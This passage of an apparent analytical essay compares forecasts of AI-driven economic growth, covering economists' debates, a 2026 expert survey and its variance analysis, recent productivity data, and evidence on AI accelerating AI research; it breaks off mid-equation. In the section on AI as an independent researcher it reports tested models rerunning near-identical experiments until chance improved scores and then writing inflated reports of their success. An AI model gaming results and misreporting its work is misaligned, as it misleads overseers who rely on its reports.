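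Davidson suggested that incomes could rise a lot without new kinds of infrastructure. If AI gave everyone the goods and services that people who spend $1 million a year enjoy now, average income would rise about 100-fold, which would take 18 years at 30% annual growth. Benjamin Jones objected that poor countries already fail to use much of today's technology because of weak property rights, corruption and conflict. Davidson thought AI could at least supply the skilled labour those countries lack. The growth models on both sides mostly leave institutions out, so using one side's numbers in the other's models wouldn't resolve this dispute.

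### Clancy and Besiroglu's debate

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Clancy and Besiroglu removed one source of disagreement by assuming that AI could do most or all of the work people do. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, lasting for at least a decade. Besiroglu, of Epoch AI, put its probability at 65%, and Clancy at 10–20%. Clancy, an economist, was a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, which is tied to effective altruism, but he evidently didn't share its better-known forecasts.

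Clancy and Besiroglu largely agreed on the structure of the model. Clancy applied Aghion and colleagues' account of steady automation to invention, where it only offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Besiroglu accepted that growth can become explosive only if automation speeds up sharply or reaches every task.

Besiroglu and Clancy disagreed about how quickly AI would automate work. Besiroglu argued that past automation needed engineers to redesign each process, while companies can improve AI across many kinds of work by buying more computing power. He expected the share of tasks AI can do to rise from 20% to 90% within a few decades at most. Clancy expected many small obstacles to slow this down. An AI might have to learn some jobs at the speed of a human apprentice because the data don't exist yet, crops take time to grow, and many professions require a licence. In advertising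 and politics, rivals might use AI mainly to cancel out each other's efforts.

Besiroglu thought AI could get around many of these obstacles. Engineers could test hundreds of rocket designs at once, for example, instead of waiting for each launch before planning the next. In his view, a critic who claims that a scarce material would stop rapid growth has to prove that the economy needs it, that nothing can replace it, and that even a huge effort couldn't raise its supply about tenfold.

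Clancy replied that no single obstacle has to meet that standard. Different industries would face different obstacles, and the products of industries without any would become so cheap that they made up little of GDP. He also considered Besiroglu's solutions speculative. By this stage they mostly disagreed about the burden of proof. Besiroglu wanted evidence that a particular obstacle would persist, while Clancy wanted evidence that AI would overcome nearly all of them.

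Clancy ended by saying that he didn't trust economic models to predict an economy so different from any in the past. He suspected, for the same reason, that intelligence might be less powerful than AI optimists assume. But doubting the models doesn't require doubting the power of intelligence, because inventors can test an idea and try again, which forecasters of the distant future can't do. He proposed that they meet again when income per person had tripled, which would take about 55 years at 2% growth and just over four at 30%.

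### Hammond's critique of the method

The economist Samuel Hammond argues that growth models are useful thought experiments but poor tools for predicting explosive growth. In the simplest model with full automation, output is proportional to accumulated capital raised to some power. Growth is steady if the exponent is exactly one, fades if it is slightly lower, and explodes if it is slightly higher. Hammond concludes that a model this sensitive shouldn't be used to support a forecast of explosive growth. But Davidson uses the same sensitivity to question forecasts of steady growth, so it is a reason to be uncertain about both forecasts.

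Hammond also disputes the return to research of 0.32 in Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument, which he expects to fall towards zero as ideas get harder to find. If AI could do every job, land earned 5% of income and investment could expand every input except land, growth would accelerate unless the return fell to 0.05 or below, a drop of more than five-sixths. If people still did some of the work, a much smaller drop would be enough to prevent acceleration.

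His strongest structural objection is that an advantage of scale in one business may not carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria that grows can spend more on finding efficient ways to make pizza, but customers eventually want hamburgers too, and the pizza methods may not work for those. As the economy produces more kinds of goods, it spreads its research across more products. Davidson had examined a model of this kind, in which new firms dilute research just enough to keep growth steady. Davidson found the model hard to believe because it implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, while many real markets have become more concentrated.

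Hammond's argument about consumption is less convincing. He argues that people have limited time to enjoy what AI produces, so output can't grow faster than their demand for it. That matters for how much growth would improve people's lives. But GDP also includes investment, and an economy that used most of its output to build chips, power stations and robots could grow very fast for years before consumers benefited much.

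Hammond bases his own forecast on a different reading of history, the economist Thomas Philippon's finding that productivity has risen by roughly equal amounts each year, not equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by one point a year, it grows by 1% at first but only 0.5% by the time it reaches 200. If AI tripled the yearly gain at the start, growth would jump to 3% and then decline as productivity rose. Hammond therefore expects AI to bring a possibly dramatic but temporary acceleration, and doubts that growth would ever stay at 30%. This choice of trend affects his forecast at least as much as his criticism of the explosive models does.

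### The frameworks side by side

The frameworks also treat AI's future abilities very differently. Some hold them fixed or take them as given, while others calculate how they will improve:

| Framework | Structure | Key parameter | Future AI capability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Adds up cost savings across tasks | Share of tasks affected | Stays close to the models in early experiments | 0.07 points of productivity growth a year |
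| Aghion and Bunel | Same formula | Share of tasks exposed to AI | Gets cheaper to use | 0.68 points a year |
| Nordhaus | Information capital and labour produce output | Elasticity between capital and labour | Computing improves steadily | No singularity soon |
| Jones and Tonetti | Machines gradually take over complementary tasks | Pace of automation | Follows past automation or the computer industry | Growth of 2% to nearly 10% in 2040 |
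| Narayanan and Kapoor | Stages from invention to adoption | Speed of adoption, without a number | Keeps improving quickly | Transformation over decades, with no growth forecast |
| Cotra | Computing power determines AI's abilities | Computation needed to match the brain | Improves with spending, chips and algorithms | 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050 |
| Roodman | Growth rises with the size of the world economy | How strongly growth responds to size | Not in the model | Infinite output around 2047 if the trend held |
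| Davidson | AI restores the loop between output, labour and ideas | How well AI replaces workers | Uncertain, with separate odds | About 30% chance of explosive growth by 2100 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Investment expands AI labour and research | Returns to research and investment | Assumes AI can broadly replace workers | About even odds of automation and explosive growth this century |
| *GATE* | Investment buys computing power, which automates tasks | Computing power needed for full automation | Improves as investment grows | Growth above 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks |

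## What a survey of economists and AI experts says about the source of disagreement

The frameworks that forecast the fastest growth generally also assume the most capable AI. After comparing fourteen published forecasts in late 2025, Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He attributed the disagreement mainly to how quickly forecasters expected AI to improve, and less to their views on how much AI affects the economy today, how quickly people will adopt it and how well it can substitute for human work. In a survey that Karger and colleagues published in March 2026, however, disagreement about what AI would do to the economy explained far more of the spread in economists' growth forecasts than disagreement about how capable AI would become.

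### The evidence in published forecasts

The assumptions behind the forecasts fit Cunningham's explanation. Most of the low forecasts assume that AI won't be much better than the models of 2023. Goldman Sachs, for example, used a seven-point difficulty scale for work activities, assumed that AI could do only those in the first four levels, and left out outdoor and physical jobs.

Korinek and Suh's figure of 18% a year instead comes from a scenario in which AI can do every job within 20 years. They also ran a business-as-usual scenario in which some tasks are always too complex for machines. The same equations can therefore describe an ordinary economy or a transformed one, depending on what AI is assumed to be able to do.

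A newer model of the economy from the Anthropic Institute (Jones, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) similarly takes different paths of AI progress as inputs, three in this case. With modest progress, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. With extreme progress, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy grows by 15% a year.

But published forecasts can't show how much of the gap comes from different assumptions about what AI can do. The high forecasts assume very capable AI and use growth models in which it raises growth a lot. Most of the low ones assume limited AI and use a formula that couldn't produce explosive growth whatever AI could do. They don't show how much growth the OECD's economists, for example, would expect if AI could do every job. To find out, someone has to ask economists and AI experts how much growth they would expect from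 the same AI.

### Three versions of 2030

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the US public between October 2025 and February 2026. Of the AI experts, 27 came from AI companies and 25 were policy researchers. Respondents took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

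They considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030:

| Scenario | Software | Research and writing | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of freelance jobs that take an expert a day | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student | Unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | Helps laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Do dishes as fast as people, and drive taxis anywhere people can |
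| Rapid | Outperforms every freelance engineer | Does years of research in months or days, and writes prize-quality books | Help in any home or factory in the world |

Respondents gave each scenario a probability. They then forecast the economy under each one and made an overall forecast based on what they expected to happen. The instructions explained that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. AI also had to do the work as cheaply and reliably as people.

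### Growth forecasts with and without rapid AI

The table gives each group's average probability for the rapid scenario and its median growth forecasts. The 2030 forecasts are for average yearly growth over 2025–2029, and the 2050 forecasts are for average yearly growth over 2045–2049.

| Group | Chance of rapid scenario | Overall growth, 2030 | Overall growth, 2050 | Growth if rapid, 2030 | Growth if rapid, 2050 |
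|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 18.1% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance, but expected growth to stay close to its recent average of 2.4%. Their forecast for the late 2020s was still higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with.

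In the rapid scenario, the economists' forecasts imply an economy 25% larger in 2050 than their overall forecasts do. Growth of 3.5% would still be below the US average of about 4% for 1951–1973. One reason is that they forecast a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62.6% to 55%, with AI causing roughly half of the decline. Output per hour would therefore grow faster than total output, at 4.0% a year.

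The AI experts' 5.3% is also far below explosive growth, but they disagreed among themselves much more than the economists did. The middle half of their forecasts for 2050 in the rapid scenario ran from 3.1% to 10%, compared with 3.0% to 4.5% for economists. At least a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% or more in that scenario.

Economists and AI experts differed little about how likely rapid AI was. Using the AI experts' probability of 16% would have raised the economists' overall growth forecast for 2050 by only about 0.02 percentage points. Keeping their own probability but using the AI experts' growth forecast for the rapid scenario would have raised it by about 0.25 points.

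### Why economists expected so little growth

The economists' most common explanation was slow and uneven diffusion, and many compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also expected problems such as an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset some of AI's benefits. Some mentioned the time needed to build power stations, data centres and robot factories. According to Karger and colleagues, several economists doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever had.

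Several of these reasons would apply however capable AI became. For example, AI that could do every job wouldn't by itself end a trade war, although it could make up for a shrinking workforce. The lack of a precedent is a prior about growth rather than a specific obstacle.

Some economists thought very capable AI might reduce growth through social unrest, war, large numbers of people leaving work or the loss of human control over AI. One wrote that a catastrophe could reduce growth to zero. A low growth forecast for the rapid scenario therefore doesn't always mean the forecaster expects AI to have little effect. The economists' typical 80% range for growth in 2050 in that scenario was 1–7%.

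Respondents with the highest overall growth forecasts for 2030 emphasised scientific breakthroughs, which they expected to outweigh other problems. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure. For example, it isn't clear whether statisticians would count an expansion into outer space.

### Separating disagreement about AI from disagreement about its effects

Karger and colleagues measured the two kinds of disagreement by splitting the variance of the forecasts. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it rises as forecasts spread out.

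Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, both expect growth of 2% without rapid AI. The table shows three ways they might differ about the rest, with Ann's figure first:

| | Chance of rapid AI | Growth with rapid AI | Overall forecast | Variance from disagreement about AI | Variance from disagreement about effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree about AI | 60%, 20% | 12%, 12% | 8%, 4% | 4 | 0 |
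| They disagree about its effects | 40%, 40% | 12%, 4% | 6%, 2.8% | 0 | 6.4 |
| They disagree about AI but expect small effects | 60%, 20% | 3%, 3% | 2.6%, 2.2% | 0.04 | 0 |

In the first row, each overall forecast is two points from the average of 6%, which gives a variance of 4. In the second, Ann's and Ben's growth forecasts for the rapid scenario are each four points from their average of 8%. Four squared is 16, and the scenario has a 40% chance of occurring, so it adds 6.4.

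Ann and Ben are also uncertain themselves. Ann doesn't know which scenario will occur, or exactly how fast the economy would grow in it. The full calculation therefore has four parts, and for the economists' growth forecasts it gives these shares:

| Source of variance | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
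| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about growth within a given scenario was roughly 50 times as important as disagreement about which scenario would occur. The pattern was similar for employment, inequality and household income. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement within scenarios accounted for 39.7% of the variance, compared with only 0.2% for disagreement about which scenario would occur.

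In Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), Tyler Cowen quotes a summary that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities. That figure is the sum of the last two rows of the table. Nearly all of it comes from each economist's own uncertainty, and only 0.3% comes from disagreement between economists.

### What a one-point effect does to the calculation

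In this method, the contribution of disagreement about AI's progress is the variance of people's probabilities multiplied by the square of the growth gap between scenarios. Ann and Ben disagree about AI equally in the first and third rows of their table, but the gap falls from ten points to one, so the contribution falls from 4 to 0.04.

The economists' 2030 forecasts also imply average growth about one percentage point higher in the rapid AI scenario than in the other two. This estimate follows from the forecasts' total variance of about 2.2, about 5% of which came from differences between scenarios, and a 14% chance of rapid AI.

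Because the gap was so small, disagreement about whether rapid AI would arrive could hardly have mattered. Even if half the economists had been certain that it would and half certain that it wouldn't, the largest possible disagreement, this would have contributed about 0.24 to the variance, less than the 0.36 from disagreement about growth within scenarios. With the economists' actual probabilities, the two contributions would have been equal only if they had expected rapid AI to add about seven percentage points to growth.

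Economists disagreed about AI despite the 0.3% figure. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario anywhere from a 17% to a 60% chance, but economists didn't expect growth to depend much on which scenario happened.

That expectation is a view about economics, so the survey is still evidence against Cunningham's diagnosis. But that evidence is mainly the economists' forecast of 3.5% growth if AI progresses rapidly, and the variance calculation adds little.

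### Problems with the survey

The test is less direct than it looks because the survey's growth forecasts and AI scenarios cover different dates. The scenarios are set at the end of 2030, but the first forecast covers 2025–2029, before the AI they describe has to exist. The second covers 2045–2049, when AI could be very different. Two economists who expect the moderate scenario in 2030 might imagine very different AI in 2050, and the calculation would count that difference as disagreement about economic effects.

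Karger and colleagues also had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, because they had asked for a range of growth forecasts only for the rapid scenario and overall. Their analysis therefore counts disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about effects too. This probably matters little for 2030, because economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart. Separating the scenarios would shift perhaps 1% of the variance from disagreement about effects to disagreement about progress.

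Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people can imagine different AI when given the same scenario, because each scenario combines progress in software, research, creative work and robotics. Respondents who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics than described. Because they tended to depart in the same direction, Karger and colleagues think the effect on the results was small.

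#### Forecasts that the calculation leaves out

The calculation also excludes incoherent answers. Suppose an economist gives rapid AI a 40% chance and expects growth of about 10% if it arrives, but is almost certain that growth will be 2–3% overall. No forecast for the other scenarios could make those answers consistent. Karger and colleagues say they removed 11–21% of economists' answers for this reason, depending on the question, though a table in their appendix gives 6–16%. Economists who consider rapid AI both likely and important give such answers more often, so removing these answers may make AI's progress look less important than it is.

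Very high forecasts also have limited influence on the survey's results. Respondents gave their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth, so a respondent's 5% chance of explosive growth may not show up in their answers. When Karger and colleagues pooled the forecasts, they also counted any growth forecast above 10% as 10%. This prevents a few extreme answers from dominating the result, but those answers are the closest to the forecasts in dispute.

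#### What respondents saw, and who took part

The survey showed respondents past growth rates, and Karger and colleagues think this may have kept forecasts too close to those rates. Davidson had raised the same concern about an earlier survey. The scenario question also told respondents how an earlier expert panel had answered, which may have brought their probabilities closer together.

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those contacted, and only two were from the list of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Without that adjustment, the economists' median for 2050 in the rapid scenario would have been 4.0% instead of 3.5%, a large difference compared with the estimated effect of rapid AI, which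 is about one percentage point.

They also concede that their sample may not represent people in the AI industry with the most extreme views. Including more of these people could change the result a lot, because the calculation squares the gap between scenarios.

A second survey suggests that economists outside this sample also forecast low growth. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts who answer monthly questions about AI, completed a shorter version of the main survey. The panel's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, but the median overall growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both. The two surveys had different respondents, so the comparison doesn't show how the same economists' growth forecasts would change if they changed their minds about AI.

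Both surveys ended about eight months before the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026, so the probabilities respondents gave may be out of date. News about AI progress gives respondents less reason to change their views on how much growth a given level of AI would produce.

### How far Cunningham and the survey conflict

Cunningham compares published forecasts that differ enormously, whereas Karger and colleagues compare people whose forecasts are mostly close together. The middle half of economists expected overall growth of 2–3% a year in 2025–2029. The survey can explain why one economist expects 2% and another 3%, but it does little to explain why GATE produces 30%.

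Cunningham's diagnosis best fits the two highest published forecasts, in which AI eventually does all work. It fits the others less well. Aghion and Bunel's estimate is much higher than Acemoglu's largely because they interpret the evidence on existing AI differently. AI Frontiers attributes the gap between Goldman Sachs and the OECD to how quickly regulation, liability and company habits will let firms use AI, which doesn't fit the diagnosis. It also describes a dispute over which jobs AI can do, which does fit, and one over whether AI can automate innovation, which fits only partly because the answer depends on how research works as well as on AI's abilities.

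The survey and Cunningham conflict most clearly over very capable AI. If forecasters disagreed only about how capable AI will be, economists who assumed the same capabilities as the explosive-growth modellers should have made similar growth forecasts. Assuming AI that surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% in 2050. In GATE, growth can exceed 20% with much less capable AI.

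Part of that difference comes from how much work AI does. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected generative AI to assist with only 24% of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. They also expected unemployment of 6%. GATE has no comparable delay between AI becoming able to do a task and firms using it. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario likewise starts from the share of work AI performs, so it already includes adoption.

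Cost may also explain some of the difference. The survey's definition allowed AI to cost as much as a human worker, but no more. Replacing a worker with equally expensive AI saves nothing at first, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, whereas AI labour in GATE keeps getting more plentiful. Economists who imagined AI that only matched human costs had good reason to expect less growth.

Cunningham counted adoption among the economic questions on which he thought forecasters differed less. The economists' answers contradict this, because slow adoption was their most common reason for expecting modest growth. His diagnosis would be easier to defend if "AI progress" meant the work AI does in practice and what it costs. A future survey could test that version by specifying both for every year of the forecast and including more people who expect explosive growth.

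## What economic data and forecasting records show so far

US productivity grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.3% a year in the decade after 2004, and labour's share of business income has fallen to its lowest level on record. Nordhaus expected both changes before a singularity. But neither is large enough to show whose model is right, and both have explanations that don't involve AI.

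### Nordhaus's tests on current data

| Test | Nordhaus's figure | Recent figure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | TFP up 1.0% a year, 2000–2014 | Output per hour up 2.1%, year to third quarter of 2026 | Slightly towards a singularity |
| Capital share of income | About 40%, 2015 | 47.2%, second quarter of 2026 | Towards |
| Capital-output ratio | Down 0.2% a year, 2000–2012 | No official estimate for 2026 yet | Unclear |
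| Information capital | 10.1% of private capital, 2012 | Equipment and software investment about 4% of GDP, first half of 2025 | Probably towards |

#### Productivity

The 2.1% figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, is for output per hour, whereas Nordhaus used total factor productivity (TFP). Dividing by 1.5, the usual conversion, gives TFP growth of about 1.4%, or less if heavy investment explains part of the rise. Much of the growth is also recent. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6% for the third quarter alone, so the previous three quarters averaged only about 1.6%.

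One good year says little, because productivity growth varies a lot from year to year. Suppose its standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points, and that economists want a change in the average to be twice its standard error before they believe it. The number of years they need is then (2 × 1.5 / extra growth)²:

| Forecast | Extra growth in output per hour, points a year | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
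| Acemoglu | 0.1 | 900 |
| Cowen | 0.5 | 36 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 1.0 | 9 |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | 4 |
| Growth of 18% a year | About 16 | Less than 1 |

National statistics will therefore never confirm Acemoglu's estimate, though they could refute it if growth rose a lot. They would show explosive growth almost at once. So far they contradict only the forecasts that growth would rise early. For example, Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario starts with growth of 4.2% a year, twice the latest figure.

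#### Capital and labour shares

According to the bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, workers received 52.8% of business income. Nordhaus counted the rest as capital income, which puts capital's share at 47.2%. His trend, which rises 0.47 percentage points a year from about 40% in 2015, would have reached only 45% by now. If capital's share keeps rising at its average pace since 2015, it will reach his 80% mark around 2076 instead of 2100.

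That date depends on an old version of the data. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in the current version, labour's share has mostly been 54–57% since 2010, so capital's share was already 43–46%. If capital's share was 44% in 2015, the same method gives a date of about 2140.

A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all US income, also fell to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent calculates in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

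The timing of the fall in labor's share of US national income fits AI poorly as an explanation. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) cites a speech in which Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dated the start of the decline to 2001. Economists disagree about how much automation, workers' weaker bargaining power and changes in how firms record income each contributed to it, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026).

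A falling labour share also fits too many theories to favour any one of them. Nordhaus's singularity and full automation in Korinek and Suh's model both require one. But Karger and colleagues note that Acemoglu, whose growth forecast is the lowest, also considers a falling share the most plausible outcome.

#### Capital stock

The government estimates the capital stock once a year, months after the year ends, so the effect of the 2026 investment boom isn't visible yet. But we can estimate its likely size. With private capital worth about 2.5 years of output, an extra 1% of GDP in net investment would raise the capital-output ratio by about 0.4% a year. That would turn Nordhaus's decline of 0.2% a year into a small rise. In his model, by contrast, effective capital outgrows output by about 9% a year at a comparable stage.

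The share of information capital also responds slowly, because computers wear out quickly. If half of all investment went into assets that lose 30% of their value a year, and half into assets that lose 5%, the first kind would make up only 18% of the capital stock in an economy growing by 2% a year. It would need about 95% of all investment to reach Nordhaus's 80% threshold. This test would therefore give a clear result only after investment data had shown the change.

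### Building data centres and using AI

GDP includes a data centre when a company builds it, whether or not the AI inside ever makes anyone more productive. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth.

That figure overstates what the economy gained from the boom. Many of the chips are imported, and GDP excludes imports. Furman also thought that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have allowed more growth elsewhere, perhaps enough to replace half of the boom's contribution.

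The gain from using AI has to be estimated separately. Workers used generative AI in 5.7% of their hours in August 2025. If it saved 27% of the labour cost of that work, as in Acemoglu's calculation, and labour is 53.5% of costs, productivity was about

0.057 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.8%

higher than it would have been without AI. Spread over the nearly three years since ChatGPT's release, that is about 0.3 percentage points a year, and it already exceeds the 0.66% that Acemoglu expected over ten years. But the 27% comes from experiments on tasks that suited AI. If the average saving in ordinary use is a third as large, the gain is under 0.3% in total.

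Some economists see no effect yet. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI. His view is compatible with the estimate above, since an extra 0.3 points a year would take decades to detect in national data.

The J-curve predicts heavy investment before any large gain in productivity. The same pattern would appear if an economy were starting to build the digital workforce that Erdil and Besiroglu describe, or if a bubble were forming. Actual spending is still far below the level in GATE's default run. To tell the other explanations apart, economists would need to check whether productivity is rising in the industries that buy AI, which is how Nordhaus tested for mismeasurement.

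### What the task-based forecasts assumed about AI

The task-based forecasts rely on evidence from models much weaker than today's. Acemoglu's figure for savings draws on two experiments, and participants in one of them, by Noy and Zhang, used the original ChatGPT. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* lists that model's task length as 36 seconds on METR's measure. By late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had reached about two hours, roughly 200 times as long. If task length has since doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo estimates, the best models can now complete tasks of about 16 hours.

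| Input | Assumption in 2023–2024 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can speed up | Judged from language models of early 2023 | Agents write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments |
| Difficulty (Goldman Sachs) | First four of seven levels | Software tasks that take a person a day or more |
| Saving per task (Acemoglu) | 27% of labour cost | Larger in coding, though estimates vary widely |
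| Physical work (Goldman Sachs) | Left out for outdoor and physical jobs | Still far behind computer-based work |

Test results can overstate how well AI does real work. Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard test, according to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder as models improve.

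Newer inputs would raise Acemoglu's estimate without changing its character. Suppose AI now pays on every exposed task, not just 23% of them, and saves half the labour cost. His formula then gives

0.199 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.535 ≈ 5.3% over ten years,

or about half a percentage point a year. That is eight times his own figure, but only about what Cowen expects. The evidence on capability therefore counts heavily against the inputs to the lowest forecasts and in favour of the timeline models that predicted rapid progress. It doesn't show how the economy responds to capable AI, which is where Karger and colleagues found most of the disagreement.

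### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In November 2026 METR published two analyses that suggest AI has begun to speed up its own development, although critics have proposed other explanations for both. The results of direct tests of AI as an independent researcher have been much less impressive.

#### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's AI progress has doubled in speed. The public case for this estimate relies on an internal version of an index that combines scores on many tests. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

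If METR is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra, who now works at METR but not on that assessment, explains why in three steps:

1. AI capability depends on computing power as well as on better software. If only software progress accelerated, it had to become about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Software research needs chips for experiments as well as people. If the two matter equally, researchers' effective labour had to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
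3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary increase grows over time and may now be about tenfold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimate a speed-up of about 12 times. Self-reports like these are weak evidence, and METR's Thomas Kwa was more cautious in July. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, which he thought implied a speed-up of more than two times.

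The finding also bears on how much of a bottleneck chips are. Cotra's second step assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between researchers and chips. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited research labour could only double research effort if the number of chips stayed the same. With 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for tasks in the whole economy, it could raise research effort by only 35%. Software progress that is two to three times as fast is hard to reconcile with either value. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly concludes that the doubling rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse, but he thinks a shortage of chips could still slow progress later. If the acceleration were only 1.3-fold, the bottom of METR's range, the evidence against a low elasticity would be weak.

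The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread he still adds to. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began to train models to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and nobody credited AI researchers for that speedup. Anthropic's acceleration came about a year later and looks much the same, so it may be a late, one-time gain from the same method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support, as it found acceleration on three of four measures by April 2026 and attributed it to reasoning models.

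#### Pretraining loss at OpenAI

The second analysis uses pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning begins. Here, the text came from OpenAI's own code. OpenAI published the figures for 13 models to encourage companies to adopt shared safety standards, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

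Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Loss is the logarithm of the number of equally likely options a model is in effect choosing between, so that number shrank by about 2% a year before the acceleration and has shrunk by about 14% a year since.

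In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing for two years to make its pretraining runs much larger. A model from around March 2026 then combined two years of research, and OpenAI could quickly build larger ones with chips it already had. On this account, people did most of the research and the pace will fall again. A few more models should show whether a backlog or a feedback loop drove the progress, because only the backlog would run out.

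Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point while publishing Anthropic's loss data. The two METR analyses therefore measure different things at different companies, and neither confirms the other.

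#### AI as an independent researcher

Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a new training technique, giving 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their work with a method in which an AI learns from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its technique slowed training, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote reports that made their work look more successful and original than it was. Two newer models, which had probably learned about the paper in training, still didn't match the human method's gain, so carrying out an idea was an obstacle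 as well as coming up with one. Owen and Bye nevertheless call recent progress exceptionally fast. In a separate test by the AI company Prime Intellect, no agent produced a fundamentally new method either.

These failures don't contradict METR's estimate. Agents can save researchers a great deal of time by writing code and running experiments, even if people still supply the ideas. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes roughly this division of labour, with people setting priorities and judging which results to pursue. METR's data also include internal models newer than those Epoch tested.

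A model with bottlenecks predicts this combination of fast assistance and weak invention for a partly automated laboratory. The combination also fits Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, in which AI speeds up research well before it can do all of it. The two models differ on what happens next. Progress should level off at perhaps two or three times its old pace if people remain the bottleneck, however good AI becomes at everything else, but should keep accelerating if AI takes over more and more of the research.

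### What interest rates imply

Bond prices offer a way to test forecasts before the growth arrives. Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish argued in a 2023 essay that if investors expected explosive growth, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be much higher. People who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save and good reason to borrow. A standard equation for the real interest rate *r* is

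*r* = impatience + θ × expected growth of consumption,

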